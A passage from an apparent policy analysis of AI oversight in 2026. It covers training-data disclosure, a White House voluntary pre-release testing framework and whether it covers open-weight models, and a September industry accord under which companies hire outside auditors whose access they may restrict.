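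The Commission could improve the record without making developers publish their data. Developers could state which hazardous subjects they filtered, by what general method, and what share of the documents they removed, as O'Brien and colleagues did. They could also publish a hash of the final dataset. An auditor who later gained access to the data could then confirm that the developer had not changed it since release, though not that the model was trained on it. The template already has an optional field for all of this information.

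### Open models and the White House's testing framework

Neither the EU nor California requires independent testing as part of these summaries. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary framework that would let developers give the government early access to their most advanced models, so that it could evaluate the models' cyber abilities before release.

Officials presented the framework to companies at a private meeting on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the framework covered only closed-source models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. The government would have 30 days to review such a model. The framework stated that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release.

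The exclusion may have been temporary. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported the next day that officials had told companies they might add open-weight models later. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached the level of the best closed ones. The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so the public could not check whether it had added open models.

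The government's reasons are also unclear. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggested the administration might want more American open models to compete with Chinese ones. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", because it depends on cooperation from developers.

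Leaving open models out does little harm to verification after release. CAISI did not need Z.AI's permission to download GLM-5.2 and test it. But a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, so testing before release is more valuable for open models than for closed ones, whose developers can still add safeguards or withdraw access after release.

Outsiders may not learn much from the framework even if it includes open models, because the executive order classifies the process for measuring cyber abilities. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to keep the benchmark secret, but none to hide how the programme works. That distinction is sensible, because publishing test questions can spoil a test in a way that publishing the rules for choosing models cannot. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for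 American Innovation has filed a freedom of information request for the framework, the same method used to get thousands of pages on Tamiflu from the EMA.

### Outside audits under the September accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The voluntary accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It was one page long and set no penalties or timeline (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly drafted it.

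On 3 December, officials and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of the accord, which remains nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) puts the deadlines for control standards and board reviews in January.

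Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch where the other companies agreed to the accord, but did not sign it. Moonshot, Z.AI and DeepSeek did not sign it either, so the accord does not cover the developers of the strongest Chinese open-weight models. This is a large omission, because in August seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report cited by Hall in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*.

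The accord could still matter for open-weight models from OpenAI and Nvidia. An auditor inside OpenAI could examine records that METR did not have when it reviewed the tests of gpt-oss, including the threshold for "High" ability and the results for each task. With access to the training data, the auditor could also check how thoroughly the company filtered it.

But the companies will hire the auditors and could restrict what the auditors see or publish, as OpenAI did with METR. Auditors working on similar terms might improve a company's safety practices without giving outsiders any new evidence. They would be more useful to the public if they could list the records they examined and the requests the company refused.
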